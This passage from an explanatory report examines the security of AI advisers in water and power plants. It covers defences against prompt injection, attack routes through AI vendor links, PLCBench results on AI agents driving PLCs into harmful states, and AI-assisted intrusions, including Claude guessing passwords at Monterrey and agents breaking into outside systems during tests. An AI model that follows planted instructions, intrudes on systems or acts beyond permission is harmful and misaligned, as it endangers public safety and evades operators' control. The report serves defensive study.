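| ARGUS | Requires support for an action from the request or unsuspicious text | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where values came from and requires trusted sources for important ones | 1.3% | 13.3% |

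The DRIFT filter offered the best protection among the defences that left the assistant useful for most tasks. It was less effective against false statements about the current situation, which succeeded 12.1% of the time, than against direct commands, which succeeded 2.4% of the time.

Restricting the tools did little to stop the attacks because they used tools that the task required. If an assistant has permission to propose opening a line, a list of approved tools won't stop an attacker from changing which line the assistant proposes to open. CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks, but the models could complete few tasks with it. Zhang and colleagues wrote the CaMeL rules for their own test, so a utility might get a better balance between blocking attacks and completing tasks with rules designed for its work.

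Tool restrictions are more useful when an attack needs a forbidden tool. In the tests by Mylonas and colleagues, the model requested such a tool 15 times under attack, and the software blocked every request. But only one of the 14 attack tasks hid an instruction in retrieved data, so the result provides little evidence about tampered documents.

Simple keyword filters are easier to evade. In Rafy's simulation, a filter reduced the unsafe commands released in 500 attack trials from 421 to 210. It missed disguised instructions and those planted in a retrieved procedure. The commands came from a program set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, so the experiment didn't measure how often an attacker could mislead a real language model.

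Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend limiting what the whole system can do. Once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to work towards this:

| Pattern | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
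| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The assistant can't use the results to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tools before it reads outside text | Planted text can change the values given to those tools |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A false document can still produce a false answer |
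| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | False values can still pass between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the program handles outside text | Planted text can alter the content the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before later steps | It addresses only some attacks in the request itself |

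An assistant that handles work orders could use the dual-model pattern. One model would extract the line number from the order, and ordinary software would pass that number to a calculation tool without showing the order to the model that plans the work. An attacker could not add a command to the plan but could still supply the wrong line number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the patterns with ten case studies, none of which involves industrial control.

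### Whether better models will solve the problem

Models have become more resistant to these attacks. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe an earlier benchmark in which attacks succeeded against GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks from their competition, and 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison favours the newer model, because the collection included attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro.

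However, a model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Across the competition's 13 models, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to attack success, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training method matter more than its general ability. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

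Resistance to one type of attack may not carry over to another. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 1% of competition attempts but in 11.1% of the runs by Zhang and colleagues. The two tests measured success differently, so the gap is approximate. Companies have released stronger models since the competition, which may do better. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the assistants and their defences depend on the current type of language model.

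Some false information would mislead even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. If a technician is responsible for reporting that a line is back in service, a forged report in the technician's name looks exactly like a real one. To detect the forgery, the assistant would need independent evidence, such as a reading from the line itself, but an attacker may have falsified that too. Xia notes that earlier studies of language-model assistants for the grid had not tested attacks that corrupt the evidence used by both the assistant and its safety check.

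## The AI system's network connection as a route to the equipment

An intruder may be able to reach the equipment through an AI system's network connection, without deceiving the AI. An AI adviser may have such a connection because it runs on a vendor's computers, for example, or because the vendor maintains it remotely.

Suppose the vendor hosts the waterworks' dosing model in its own cloud. A server at the plant sends the model flow, temperature and chlorine readings and receives a proposed dose. The server stores a password for the plant's data archive, and the vendor's staff can log in to update the software. An intruder who takes over the server can read the plant's data and look for a way to reach the PLC that controls the dosing pump. How far the intruder gets depends on which machines the server can contact and whether the password lets the intruder change data or only read it.

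### What an AI system adds

An AI system can add a cloud link, stored login details, a pooled copy of engineering data and new software suppliers. The evidence on the risks of these additions comes from other industrial connections, not from AI products.

An attacker can disrupt a plant through its cloud link without breaking into the plant itself. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks* describes laboratory tests at the University of British Columbia on a water-treatment model whose supervisory software ran in the cloud. The researchers couldn't read the encrypted messages, but by blocking selected ones they delayed pumping by about 15 minutes in one test and kept a simulated valve open more than nine minutes too long in another. A real attacker would first need control of a router between the plant and the cloud. Blocking messages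 would matter less if the AI system only made recommendations, because the PLC would keep its last setpoint.

Standing credentials are login details that software stores so that it can connect without a person typing a password. Anyone who takes over the software can use them too. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, describes this problem at a large heat and power plant. The plant's remote-access gateway stored some users' login details for a computer inside the network, so an intruder who got into the gateway could log in to that computer without another password. CERT Polska adds that energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. If an AI vendor did the same, one stolen password could give an intruder access to many customers' systems.

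To set up an AI adviser, a utility may add equipment lists, control programs and operating procedures to the readings already in its data archive. An intruder who gets into the archive would then find a description of the plant in one place. Attackers already look for such material. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies report that attackers copied control programs from the controllers before altering them. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some changes also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns.

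New suppliers bring their own staff, software and remote access. Five US agencies warn in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that owners may not realize their PLCs are exposed when an outside company has remote access to them. An AI vendor may depend on a cloud host and an outside model developer, and the utility may have no contract with either.

### A trusted data link in Poland

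The closest documented parallel to an AI system's data connection comes from an attack on a smaller Polish heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a private mobile data network that the regional grid operator ran to exchange data with power plants and wind farms. The network was separate from the public internet.

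The attacker broke into a wind farm and used its mobile router to enter the private network. A controller at the heat and power plant was on the same network and still had its default password, and it was also connected to the plant's control systems. The attacker explored those systems for a week, and on 29 December stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password.

The steam turbine and the treatment system for the plant's process water shut down. Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat and electricity. Maintenance was under way at the plant, and staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of other attacks that day.

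The private network let any device on it contact any other, although the plant needed to exchange data only with the grid operator. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It recommends blocking connections between devices and treating such a network as no safer than the internet if the plant can't check its security. US agencies have recommended private mobile networks as a way to isolate equipment, but the Polish case shows that this works only if the network also isolates its users from one another.

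CERT Polska does not mention an AI system in its account of the route, but a vendor's private connection to an AI adviser could have the same weakness if it also linked the vendor's other customers.

### Attacks made with AI

Attackers can use AI against a plant that has no AI of its own. *AI in the Breach*, a May 2026 report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes such an attack on the water and drainage utility for Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data.

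The intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the control systems and the office, and identified it as a valuable target. Claude then ran many automated password guesses against the server, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control systems.

Dragos bases its account on more than 350 files recovered from the operation, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. It concludes that the AI brought no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but let the attackers do in hours what would usually take days or weeks. It also argues that utilities need to monitor their control networks because preventive measures will become less effective. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in that advice. The failed password guesses are evidence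 that prevention can work.

The server in Monterrey was a gateway, much like the small server at the hypothetical waterworks. An AI adviser that brings readings from the control systems into the office network may need such a gateway, and attackers who know little about operational technology can now find one.

The NSA and four other agencies warned on 19 August 2026 that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to read and change data on Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The attackers looked for internet-accessible controllers with outdated software, default settings or weak passwords. The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They report no physical damage and don't say how many controllers the attackers reached.

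The attackers disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. These scripts might be harder to notice at a plant where an AI adviser already reads data from the PLCs all day.

### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

The most disruptive recent attacks on US water systems were simpler. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, the Associated Press reported (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted nationwide in July.

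The FBI and EPA's 30 July alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), covers incidents in at least seven unnamed states. The attackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some systems lost pressure and some sites flooded. Several victims had similar network setups from outside companies, which may have helped the attackers repeat their success.

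The effects varied from town to town. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff in Braham, Minnesota, noticed a faulty well, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Residents had water throughout because the town's tower usually holds a two-day supply. In Plymouth, the attackers compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected the PLCs from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand.

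State officials had not identified the attackers by 30 July. US intelligence agencies believed Iran was probably responsible, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The federal alert doesn't mention AI.

### Whether anyone has attacked through an installed AI system

None of these reports describes an attack through an installed AI system, such as an intruder using the system's credentials or its vendor's connection to reach the equipment. The reports cover only a few campaigns, so a public case may still exist.

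Such an attack could also be hard to recognize. In Poland, the attacker damaged the controller it had used to get in, and investigators could recover no data from it. They took more than three months to reconstruct the route from other records. A utility might also mistake tampering with its AI adviser for an ordinary model error, much as the Polish plant first blamed its contractor.

### From access to physical effect

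An intruder who reaches a PLC still has to make the physical process do something harmful. In the past, this took long preparation for a specific target, as with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could work out how to do this on their own.

The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four processes, such as heating a liquid or filling a tank. Five AI models each made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240. In each attempt, the agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, limited readings and a harmful goal. It had to find out how to communicate with the PLC and which values to change. An attempt succeeded if the agent held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

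| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value used to control the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Agents succeeded in 75 attempts, or 31%. In another 62, they changed a relevant value but did not reach the goal. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and the other models succeeded between 5 and 15 times each.

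One reason for the failures is that a control loop keeps correcting the process after an attacker disturbs it. The agents also succeeded less often when the goal was more precise. When they only had to keep one tank more than 85% full, they succeeded in 25 of the 34 attempts in which they had changed a relevant value. When they had to overfill one of four connected tanks while holding another between 45% and 60%, they succeeded in 11 of 33.

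The protection programmed into the PLCs had gaps. In the single-tank process, automatic recovery started at 90%, but the researchers counted anything above 85% as harmful. An attacker could therefore reach a harmful level without triggering the recovery.

Zhou and colleagues found that almost every agent that could read from a PLC could also change its values, although they had deliberately left the PLCs open to changes. On a PLC configured that way, an intruder could change a setpoint using login details meant only for supplying an AI adviser with readings.

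More process data also helped the attackers. The researchers repeated 90 of the attempts with extra measurements and information about the control loops. Among attempts that changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. An intruder who copied an adviser's data might gain a similar advantage.

Unfamiliar communication methods stopped many agents early. On two of the four PLCs, only 12 of 60 attempts got as far as reading data. When the researchers used software PLCs that all shared one common communication method, all 60 attempts changed a relevant value, and half succeeded. An AI product that offers a single interface to several makes of PLC could remove the same obstacle.

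PLCBench doesn't measure how likely a real attack is to cause damage. The agents started with network access, which the Monterrey intruder never obtained, and each faced a single PLC with no operators to intervene. The simulations also didn't model equipment damage, and 30 seconds in a harmful state may or may not break anything in a real plant.

### Ordinary weaknesses and AI integration

Some people argue that utilities should worry much less about AI than about exposed equipment and default passwords. Hammer's Substack essay *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* claims that every confirmed cyber incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility came through a weakness of this kind. The essay can't prove such a broad claim, but the official reports from 2025 and 2026 fit it well. The July attackers used PLCs open to the internet, and the attackers in the Polish case used default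 passwords and remote access that required no second login step.

TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that after the July attacks, the security company Securin found 791 controllers of one targeted model still reachable online. About seven in ten exposed units used mobile networks, according to Forescout. Contractors often install the modems, sometimes without documenting them properly, so a utility may not know that its equipment is online. A waterworks with an exposed PLC should disconnect it from the internet before working on the security of an AI adviser, because an attacker could reach the PLC without going through the adviser.

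The record is weaker evidence of how risky AI integration would be if it were common. Few control rooms appear to use AI advisers yet, so attackers have had few opportunities to target one. A new AI connection may also be the weakest point at a utility that has already secured its PLCs.

AI integration can introduce ordinary security weaknesses, such as a vendor's gateway with a default password, and AI tools now help attackers find such gateways faster. If an AI adviser only needs readings, a utility can use one-way hardware that lets data out of the control network but nothing back in. This doesn't work for an AI system with direct control, because its commands have to reach the equipment.

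## Separating the recommendation from the power to act

False measurements, planted text and a model's own mistakes can lead to wrong recommendations. One response is to accept that some recommendations will be wrong and give the AI no technical means of carrying out any of them.

### The argument for separation

The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee an AI adviser's output. Tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of, and the known defences against planted text reduce successful attacks without ending them.
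2. A wrong recommendation causes physical harm only if it reaches the equipment, either as a command from software or through a person who acts on it.
3. The utility should therefore close the software route, so that the adviser has no way to command equipment.

Separating the recommendation from the power to act doesn't prevent the harm an AI adviser can do by failing to recommend something. If the adviser shows the chlorine dose as fine when the water has changed, and staff have stopped checking for themselves, the harm comes from nobody adjusting the dose.

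The third step depends on what the utility gives up by separating the recommendation from the power to act. It gives up little when a person has hours to decide and can check the advice against other evidence. It gives up more when the process needs constant small adjustments, and separation makes no sense for tasks that no person could do in time.

Withholding access is a more reliable way to stop the AI from acting than instructing it not to. A developer can write "never change a setpoint without approval" into a model's instructions, but the model may misread the instruction, or planted text may override it. The AI's server would also still hold a working connection and password, which an intruder who took over the server could use regardless of how the model was trained. If the server has no password for the PLC and no network route to it, neither the model nor the intruder can send the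 command. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests.

A utility can tell whether an AI is unable to operate a pump or only instructed not to by asking what would happen if the AI used every means available to it to operate the pump. If the answer depends on how the model behaves, the utility is relying on an instruction.

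### Keeping commands out of the control network

The simplest change is to use a push design, in which a server inside the OT network sends selected readings out to the AI system. The AI never connects inwards, so it doesn't need the login and route into the network that it would need to fetch the data itself. CISA and its partner agencies recommend this so that the AI doesn't become a permanent way in for attackers. At the invented waterworks, the plant's server would send flow, temperature and chlorine readings to the vendor every minute, and the firewall would refuse any connection the vendor tried to open.

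An intruder at the vendor could then no longer log in to the plant as the AI system, because that login would not exist. However, the link would still carry some traffic both ways, since ordinary network protocols require the receiver to confirm that data have arrived. An attacker could use those replies to exploit a flaw in the sending software. Someone could also loosen a firewall rule during maintenance and forget to restore it.

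A data diode physically removes the return path. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), which makes these devices, describes a design in which a fibre-optic cable joins a sending unit on the OT side to a receiving unit on the other. No information can travel back, including confirmations of receipt. The sender therefore cannot detect whether a reading arrived, and the AI must work with occasional gaps in its data.

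Some systems enforce one-way flow in software instead. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that one such method, based on a common industrial messaging standard, is complicated to configure and makes one-way flow hard to guarantee.

A hardware diode blocks commands from the AI, from its vendor and from anyone who has broken into either. It does not protect the data that leave the plant, which an intruder could copy and use to plan an attack. It also lets false readings through. The diode protects only the link on which it is installed, so it would not have stopped the July 2026 attackers, who reached water-system controllers directly over the internet.

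One-way transfer also has practical drawbacks. The vendor can't update software inside the OT network through the diode, so staff have to bring updates in by another route, which needs its own protection. The recommendation can't enter through the diode either, so it has to appear on a separate screen outside the OT network, even if that screen is on the operator's desk.

Where a diode is impractical, a utility can give the AI a read-only account. This works only if the equipment enforces the restriction, which the PLCs in the PLCBench tests were not set up to do. A read-only account on a copy of the data archive is safer than one on the PLC itself, because an intruder who gained write access could alter only the copy. Neither account protects against a stolen administrator password or a software flaw that bypasses the permissions.

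With any of these designs, an operator has to type the recommended value into SCADA. The command then comes from the operator's account, and the normal limits on what that account may enter still apply. However, the operator could mistype the value. If the adviser recommends a dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre and the operator enters 25, the works would use 250 kilograms of chlorine a day instead of 25, unless the controller rejects the value or the pump can't deliver it.

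An approval button avoids typing errors, but it needs a connection from the AI's software to the equipment. An intruder who controls that software might send a command without waiting for approval, or show the operator one value and send another.

### NAMUR's route back into the control system

Plants that want automatic optimization need a way to send suggestions back to the control system. The most developed published design comes from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemical and other process plants. The design, described in *NE 177 is newly published* (2021), divides a plant's computing into three security zones: core process control, on-site monitoring and optimization, and off-site monitoring and optimization, such as in a vendor's cloud. A one-way gateway passes data out of the core zone. An AI adviser would run in one of the two optimization zones.

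Suggestions return through a separate route called verification of request. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates NE 178, the recommendation that describes this route, to March 2025. The adviser sends a request rather than writing to a controller, and separate software either carries it out or rejects it. Zhao and colleagues built a version with the six steps below. The last column applies them to a request from the invented waterworks to raise the chlorine dose by 10%.

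| Step | What the software does | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorization | Checks who sent the request and whether they may ask for this change | The adviser has a valid certificate and may request chlorine doses |
| Request verification | Checks that the request is complete and valid | It names the dose and the size of the change |
| Mapping | Translates the request into specific control values | The software finds the setpoint in the PLC, whose address the adviser doesn't know |
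| Propagation | Holds the request in a queue, ordered by priority | The request waits behind more urgent ones |
| Acceptance | Checks that the equipment is ready | The pump is in automatic mode and has no active alarm |
| Mapping verification | Calculates the new values and checks them against limits | The dose would go from 2.5 to 2.75 milligrams per litre, within a permitted range of 1.5 to 3.5 |

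If a request fails at any step, the software rejects all of it, so the plant never ends up with half of a change.

Under this design, an intruder who uses a stolen login to impersonate the adviser can make only the kinds of request that the plant has defined in advance. The intruder also learns little about the control system from the replies. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, they report a request's status without revealing internal details of the plant.

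The checks can also block a valid request from a legitimate program if it comes at a bad time. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) demonstrated this with a water tank. An outside program could request that the inlet valve be closed, but the software rejected the request if the water level was below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum, because the supply might stay off for a long time.

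Requests that are wrong but plausible remain a problem. With the invented limits in the table, a faulty analyser could cause the adviser to request a 10% increase several times in a row. The dose would rise to 2.75, then 3.03, then 3.33 milligrams per litre, and the software would reject only the fourth request. If the water uses up 0.5 milligrams per litre, the water leaving the works would by then contain about 2.8 milligrams per litre instead of 2. The tank's check has a similar weakness because it relies on a level sensor, which could also be wrong.

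The software that verifies requests also becomes a target. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier design for running in a public cloud, where more attackers could reach it. Theirs runs on a single device at the plant, which is easier to maintain, but someone who took over that device might defeat several checks at once. They also let an optimization program installed on the device skip the first step, the identity check, because only the system's manager can install it. An AI adviser installed the same way could skip that check even if an attacker had altered it.

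NAMUR's design doesn't require a person to approve each change. According to *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025), plants following NE 178 should automate the acceptance step and avoid human involvement. The step may check that the right staff are present, but this check doesn't ask for their decision. Zhao and colleagues automated the whole process and list relief for operators among its advantages. ZVEI (2021), the German electrical industry association, describes the return route as a way to close optimization loops, and Pakala and Diedrich describe it as write access for outside applications.

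A plant that runs verification of request without human approval has given the AI direct control, even though the AI has no connection to the controllers. This is safer than an open connection, and the plant could require a person's approval at the acceptance step. But installing the software isn't enough for a utility that wants the AI only to advise.

The design is also new. Zhao and colleagues found little published research on working versions, most of which are commercial products such as those from ABB and Emerson. They tried their own version on a small modular plant in a laboratory. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International has issued a *Call for Experts* for a new working group to develop the method further. NAMUR wrote the design for the process industry, and a power grid would need different checks because the effect of opening one line depends on the flows in many others.

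### An approval step that the model can't bypass

Mylonas and colleagues built an assistant for the Greek transmission network that needs a person's approval for any action with side effects. When the model proposes such an action, separate software holds it and creates an approval token, a digital permit that works once. The token is valid only for one operator, one session, one tool and the exact details of the proposed action, and by default it expires after five minutes. The operator confirms through a separate control on the dashboard. Typing "approved" into the conversation has no effect, so a message that falsely claims an operator's authority can't release the action. When the researchers tried to use a token twice, the software rejected it every time.

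They tested the assistant with four language models in 1,416 runs, including attempts to trick it. No action with side effects went ahead without approval. If the software's failure rate were above about 0.2%, the chance of seeing no failures in that many runs would be less than 5%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but many repeated the same tasks, so it describes these tests better than it predicts years of use in a control room. The protective checks took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

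The researchers then switched off the approval step, and the model carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for an operator. With the step in place, all four models stayed within the rules, although they differed in how well they did their work. A utility could replace the model without having to establish from scratch that the new one is trustworthy, provided the approval software stayed the same.

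The approval step guarantees that an operator agreed to an action, but not that the action was right. In 3 of 60 runs, the operator asked to simulate the loss of two power lines, and the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. As designed, the software held the proposal, and it would have released it if an operator had approved it without noticing the mistake. In the tests, a program played the operator and approved the proposals, so the results don't show how often people would notice such mistakes. The researchers plan to study this in a simulated control room.

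The stakes in the tests were also low, because the three actions that needed approval were a simulation of line failures and two kinds of forecast, none of which moves equipment. Mylonas and colleagues assumed that an attacker could influence the operator's requests, the measurements and the availability of other services, but couldn't tamper with the approval software. They haven't proved mathematically that the software can't be bypassed. If the same software released real switching commands, an intruder who took over its server could do far more harm than one who reached a system behind a data diode.

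### Bad advice that a person follows

Once every software route is closed, a wrong recommendation can reach the equipment only through the operator, who has the authority to change the dose. The equipment will carry out a mistaken decision just as it would a good one. An attacker who can't send a command may still get the same result by changing what the operator sees.

Separating the recommendation from the power to act makes an attack slower and harder to repeat. Suppose an AI vendor serves 50 waterworks and sends out a faulty update. If the system controls dosing directly, all 50 could receive the wrong dose within minutes. If it only recommends doses, an operator at each waterworks has to accept the advice before the dose changes, and one who refuses may warn the others. This protection weakens if all the operators have learned to trust the system, or if they rely on the same faulty data.

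Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* (2026), an article by the security consultant Denrich Sananda, argues that oversight fails when recommendations come without an explanation or when operators receive so many alerts that they start approving them automatically. Such automatic approval is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough independent checking. Requiring a person to decide therefore helps most when there are few decisions and the operator has evidence that didn't come from the AI.

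### The case for direct control

People are too slow for some tasks. The table compares typical times for several tasks on a power grid.

| Task | Typical time | Could a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited high-voltage line | About a tenth of a second | No |
| Provide the first reserves after a sudden change in grid frequency | Up to 30 seconds in continental Europe | No |
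| Adjust power stations to match demand | Every five minutes in many electricity markets | Yes, but with little time to check |
| Choose a switching plan for the next day | Hours | Yes |

Conventional equipment already does the fastest tasks, so they aren't a strong reason to use AI. A protective relay, for example, follows fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. It doesn't need a recommendation from an AI system, and it can keep working if that system fails.

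The argument is stronger for adjustments every few minutes. If an AI system tuned 20 setpoints every five minutes, an operator would have to approve 5,760 changes a day, or one every 15 seconds. Nobody could examine each one properly, so the approval would become a formality. The utility could ask for fewer changes, but it would lose some of the savings or stability that frequent adjustment provides.

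Human approval can also add risk, because people mistype values, get tired and respond late. Zhao and colleagues argue that automatic changes reduce both downtime and human error. If the AI's mistakes are rarer or smaller than the operators', a rule that keeps it from acting could make the plant less safe.

Industry has made a similar transition before. IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI* traces the history of advanced process control, software that uses a mathematical model of a plant to choose setpoints. In the 1970s, engineers ran the models on separate computers and studied the results. From the mid-1980s, the software gave live recommendations, which most operators overrode at first. In the 1990s, plants let it change settings within narrow bounds. It now runs around the clock on thousands of industrial units, where operators can still override it.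 The transition took about 30 years. The article places most industrial AI at the first stage, with a few systems starting to make recommendations.

TwinThread, a company that sells industrial AI, sponsored the article. The article's main recent example is a pet-food manufacturer, where a bad setting can spoil a batch but is unlikely to endanger a town. The history still shows that engineers have moved from advice to control before. When plants first let the software act, the models became less accurate over time, and engineers learned that the models needed continual maintenance.

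Google's data centres made the same change with AI much faster. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a trial at a working site. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explained that Google then went further because operators, though they had learned from the recommendations, found that carrying them out took too much effort.

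The newer system took a snapshot of the cooling equipment every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible actions and chose those that should use the least energy within safety limits. It then made the changes itself. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months, and by August 2018 the system was running in several data centres.

Google restricted what its cooling AI could do. The AI discarded actions when it was too uncertain about their effects. Software in the cloud checked each remaining action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checked the action against a separate set of limits. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the cooling to conventional automatic rules. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some possible savings.

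The other well-known case is a chemical plant in Japan. In early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the materials company JSR let an AI system run a distillation column there for 35 days. The system, which had learned by trial and error in a simulator, adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand. It had to maintain product quality and a suitable liquid level while using as much waste heat as possible. In March 2023, Yokogawa announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had adopted the system for regular use. The company reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control.

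These figures come from the companies that developed the systems and are several years old, so they are weak evidence of how either the Google or the Japanese system performs in 2026. Results elsewhere have been more modest. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes trials by Google and the cooling company Trane that saved about 9% at one site and 13% at another.

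They don't show how much of the saving depends on direct control, either. To measure that, a plant would have to compare the AI acting alone with operators who follow the same AI's recommendations. The Japanese plant's figure instead compares the AI with operators working by hand. Google's recommendations saved 40% in the 2016 trial, more than the roughly 30% it later reported for direct control, although the measurements aren't directly comparable. The clearest benefit of direct control at Google was that staff no longer had to make the changes themselves.

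Both cases show that AI can control industrial equipment for long periods under suitable conditions. They provide less evidence about attacks, since neither company reported a test with falsified sensor readings. A mistake at a waterworks may also be harder to undo than one in a data centre, because people may already have drunk the water.

### Direct control within fixed limits

A utility can compromise by letting the AI change settings within a range that engineers have judged safe and leaving any change outside it to people. The AI can then make frequent small adjustments, and engineers know how large its worst mistake could be.

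Suppose the waterworks lets its AI set the chlorine dose anywhere between 2 and 3 milligrams per litre and change it by no more than 0.1 an hour (both limits are invented). The water should leave the works with 2 milligrams per litre and normally uses up 0.5 before then, so the right dose is 2.5. If the AI wrongly raises the dose to 3, the water will leave with 2.5 milligrams per litre instead of 2. The increase takes at least five hours, which gives staff time to notice.

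The same limits can stop the AI from setting the right dose. If a flood brings in water that uses up 1.5 milligrams per litre, the works needs a dose of 3.5, but the AI has to stop at 3, so an operator must take over. Wider limits would let the AI handle the flood but would also allow a larger overdose on an ordinary day. The engineers have to choose a range for normal conditions and make sure someone recognizes when conditions are no longer normal.

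The limits protect the plant only if the AI can't change them. They should be in the PLC or another controller that the AI's account can't reprogram. If they are in the AI's own software, an error or an intruder could remove them. The connection that carries the AI's commands also needs protection. A separate request route like NAMUR's would at least keep the AI from contacting the PLC directly.

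To detect a false chlorine reading, staff also need a measurement that the AI doesn't use, such as regular hand-held tests or a second analyser. The speed limit on changes should match how often staff check, since a limit that gives them five hours helps little if they test the water once a day.

The plant must be able to run without the AI. CISA recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, and engineers have to decide in advance what happens to the setpoint when the plant switches over. Holding the last dose is reasonable for an hour of steady flow, but could be dangerous if the AI had just made a mistake. Operators also need regular practice, because they are most likely to have to take over in unusual conditions, when manual operation is hardest.

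Before any of this, the utility can run the AI as an adviser for several months and compare its proposals with what operators did and what happened next. The trial should cover different seasons and water sources. It can't show how the system will behave in a rare emergency or under attack, so the fixed limits have to be safe even if the AI chooses the worst value they allow.

Some decisions have no safe range of this kind. A breaker is either open or closed, and whether it is safe to open depends on how much power the other lines are carrying at that moment. A utility would need either an action gate that calculates the resulting power flows before each switching operation or a person who decides.

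## What human approval adds and how it fails

A person who must approve each recommendation may know things that are not in the data. An operator at the hypothetical waterworks may remember that a technician recalibrated the chlorine analyser this morning, or that a crew is about to work on the dosing pump. But the operator can also approve a dose without checking anything, and the plant's log will look the same as if they had checked.

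### What an approver needs

An operator approving an AI's advice needs information that doesn't come from the AI. If the screen shows only the proposed dose and the analyser reading it is based on, the two will agree even when the reading is wrong. This can happen even under what Leyli-abadi and colleagues call full human control with AI assistance, where the AI may gather and combine the information and possibly select the decision, leaving the operator to carry it out. The operator is formally in control but may have nothing to compare the advice with.

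The approver also needs time. If a proper check of a dose takes four minutes and a new recommendation arrives every five, the operator has one minute in five for the rest of the plant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard confirmation by tired or overloaded people as a safety risk in itself, because such people may approve unsafe actions.

Time to review a proposal helps little if the operator lacks the skill to judge it. The operator should be able to estimate the dose without the AI adviser, or a wrong proposal will look as reasonable as a right one.

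Finally, the operator must be free to refuse. If approving takes one click and refusing means writing a report, people will tend to approve. Refusal also needs a safe outcome. An operator who turns down a new dose can usually keep the pump at the old one for a while, but turning down the only available plan for relieving an overloaded power line leaves the line overloaded.

### Errors of omission and commission

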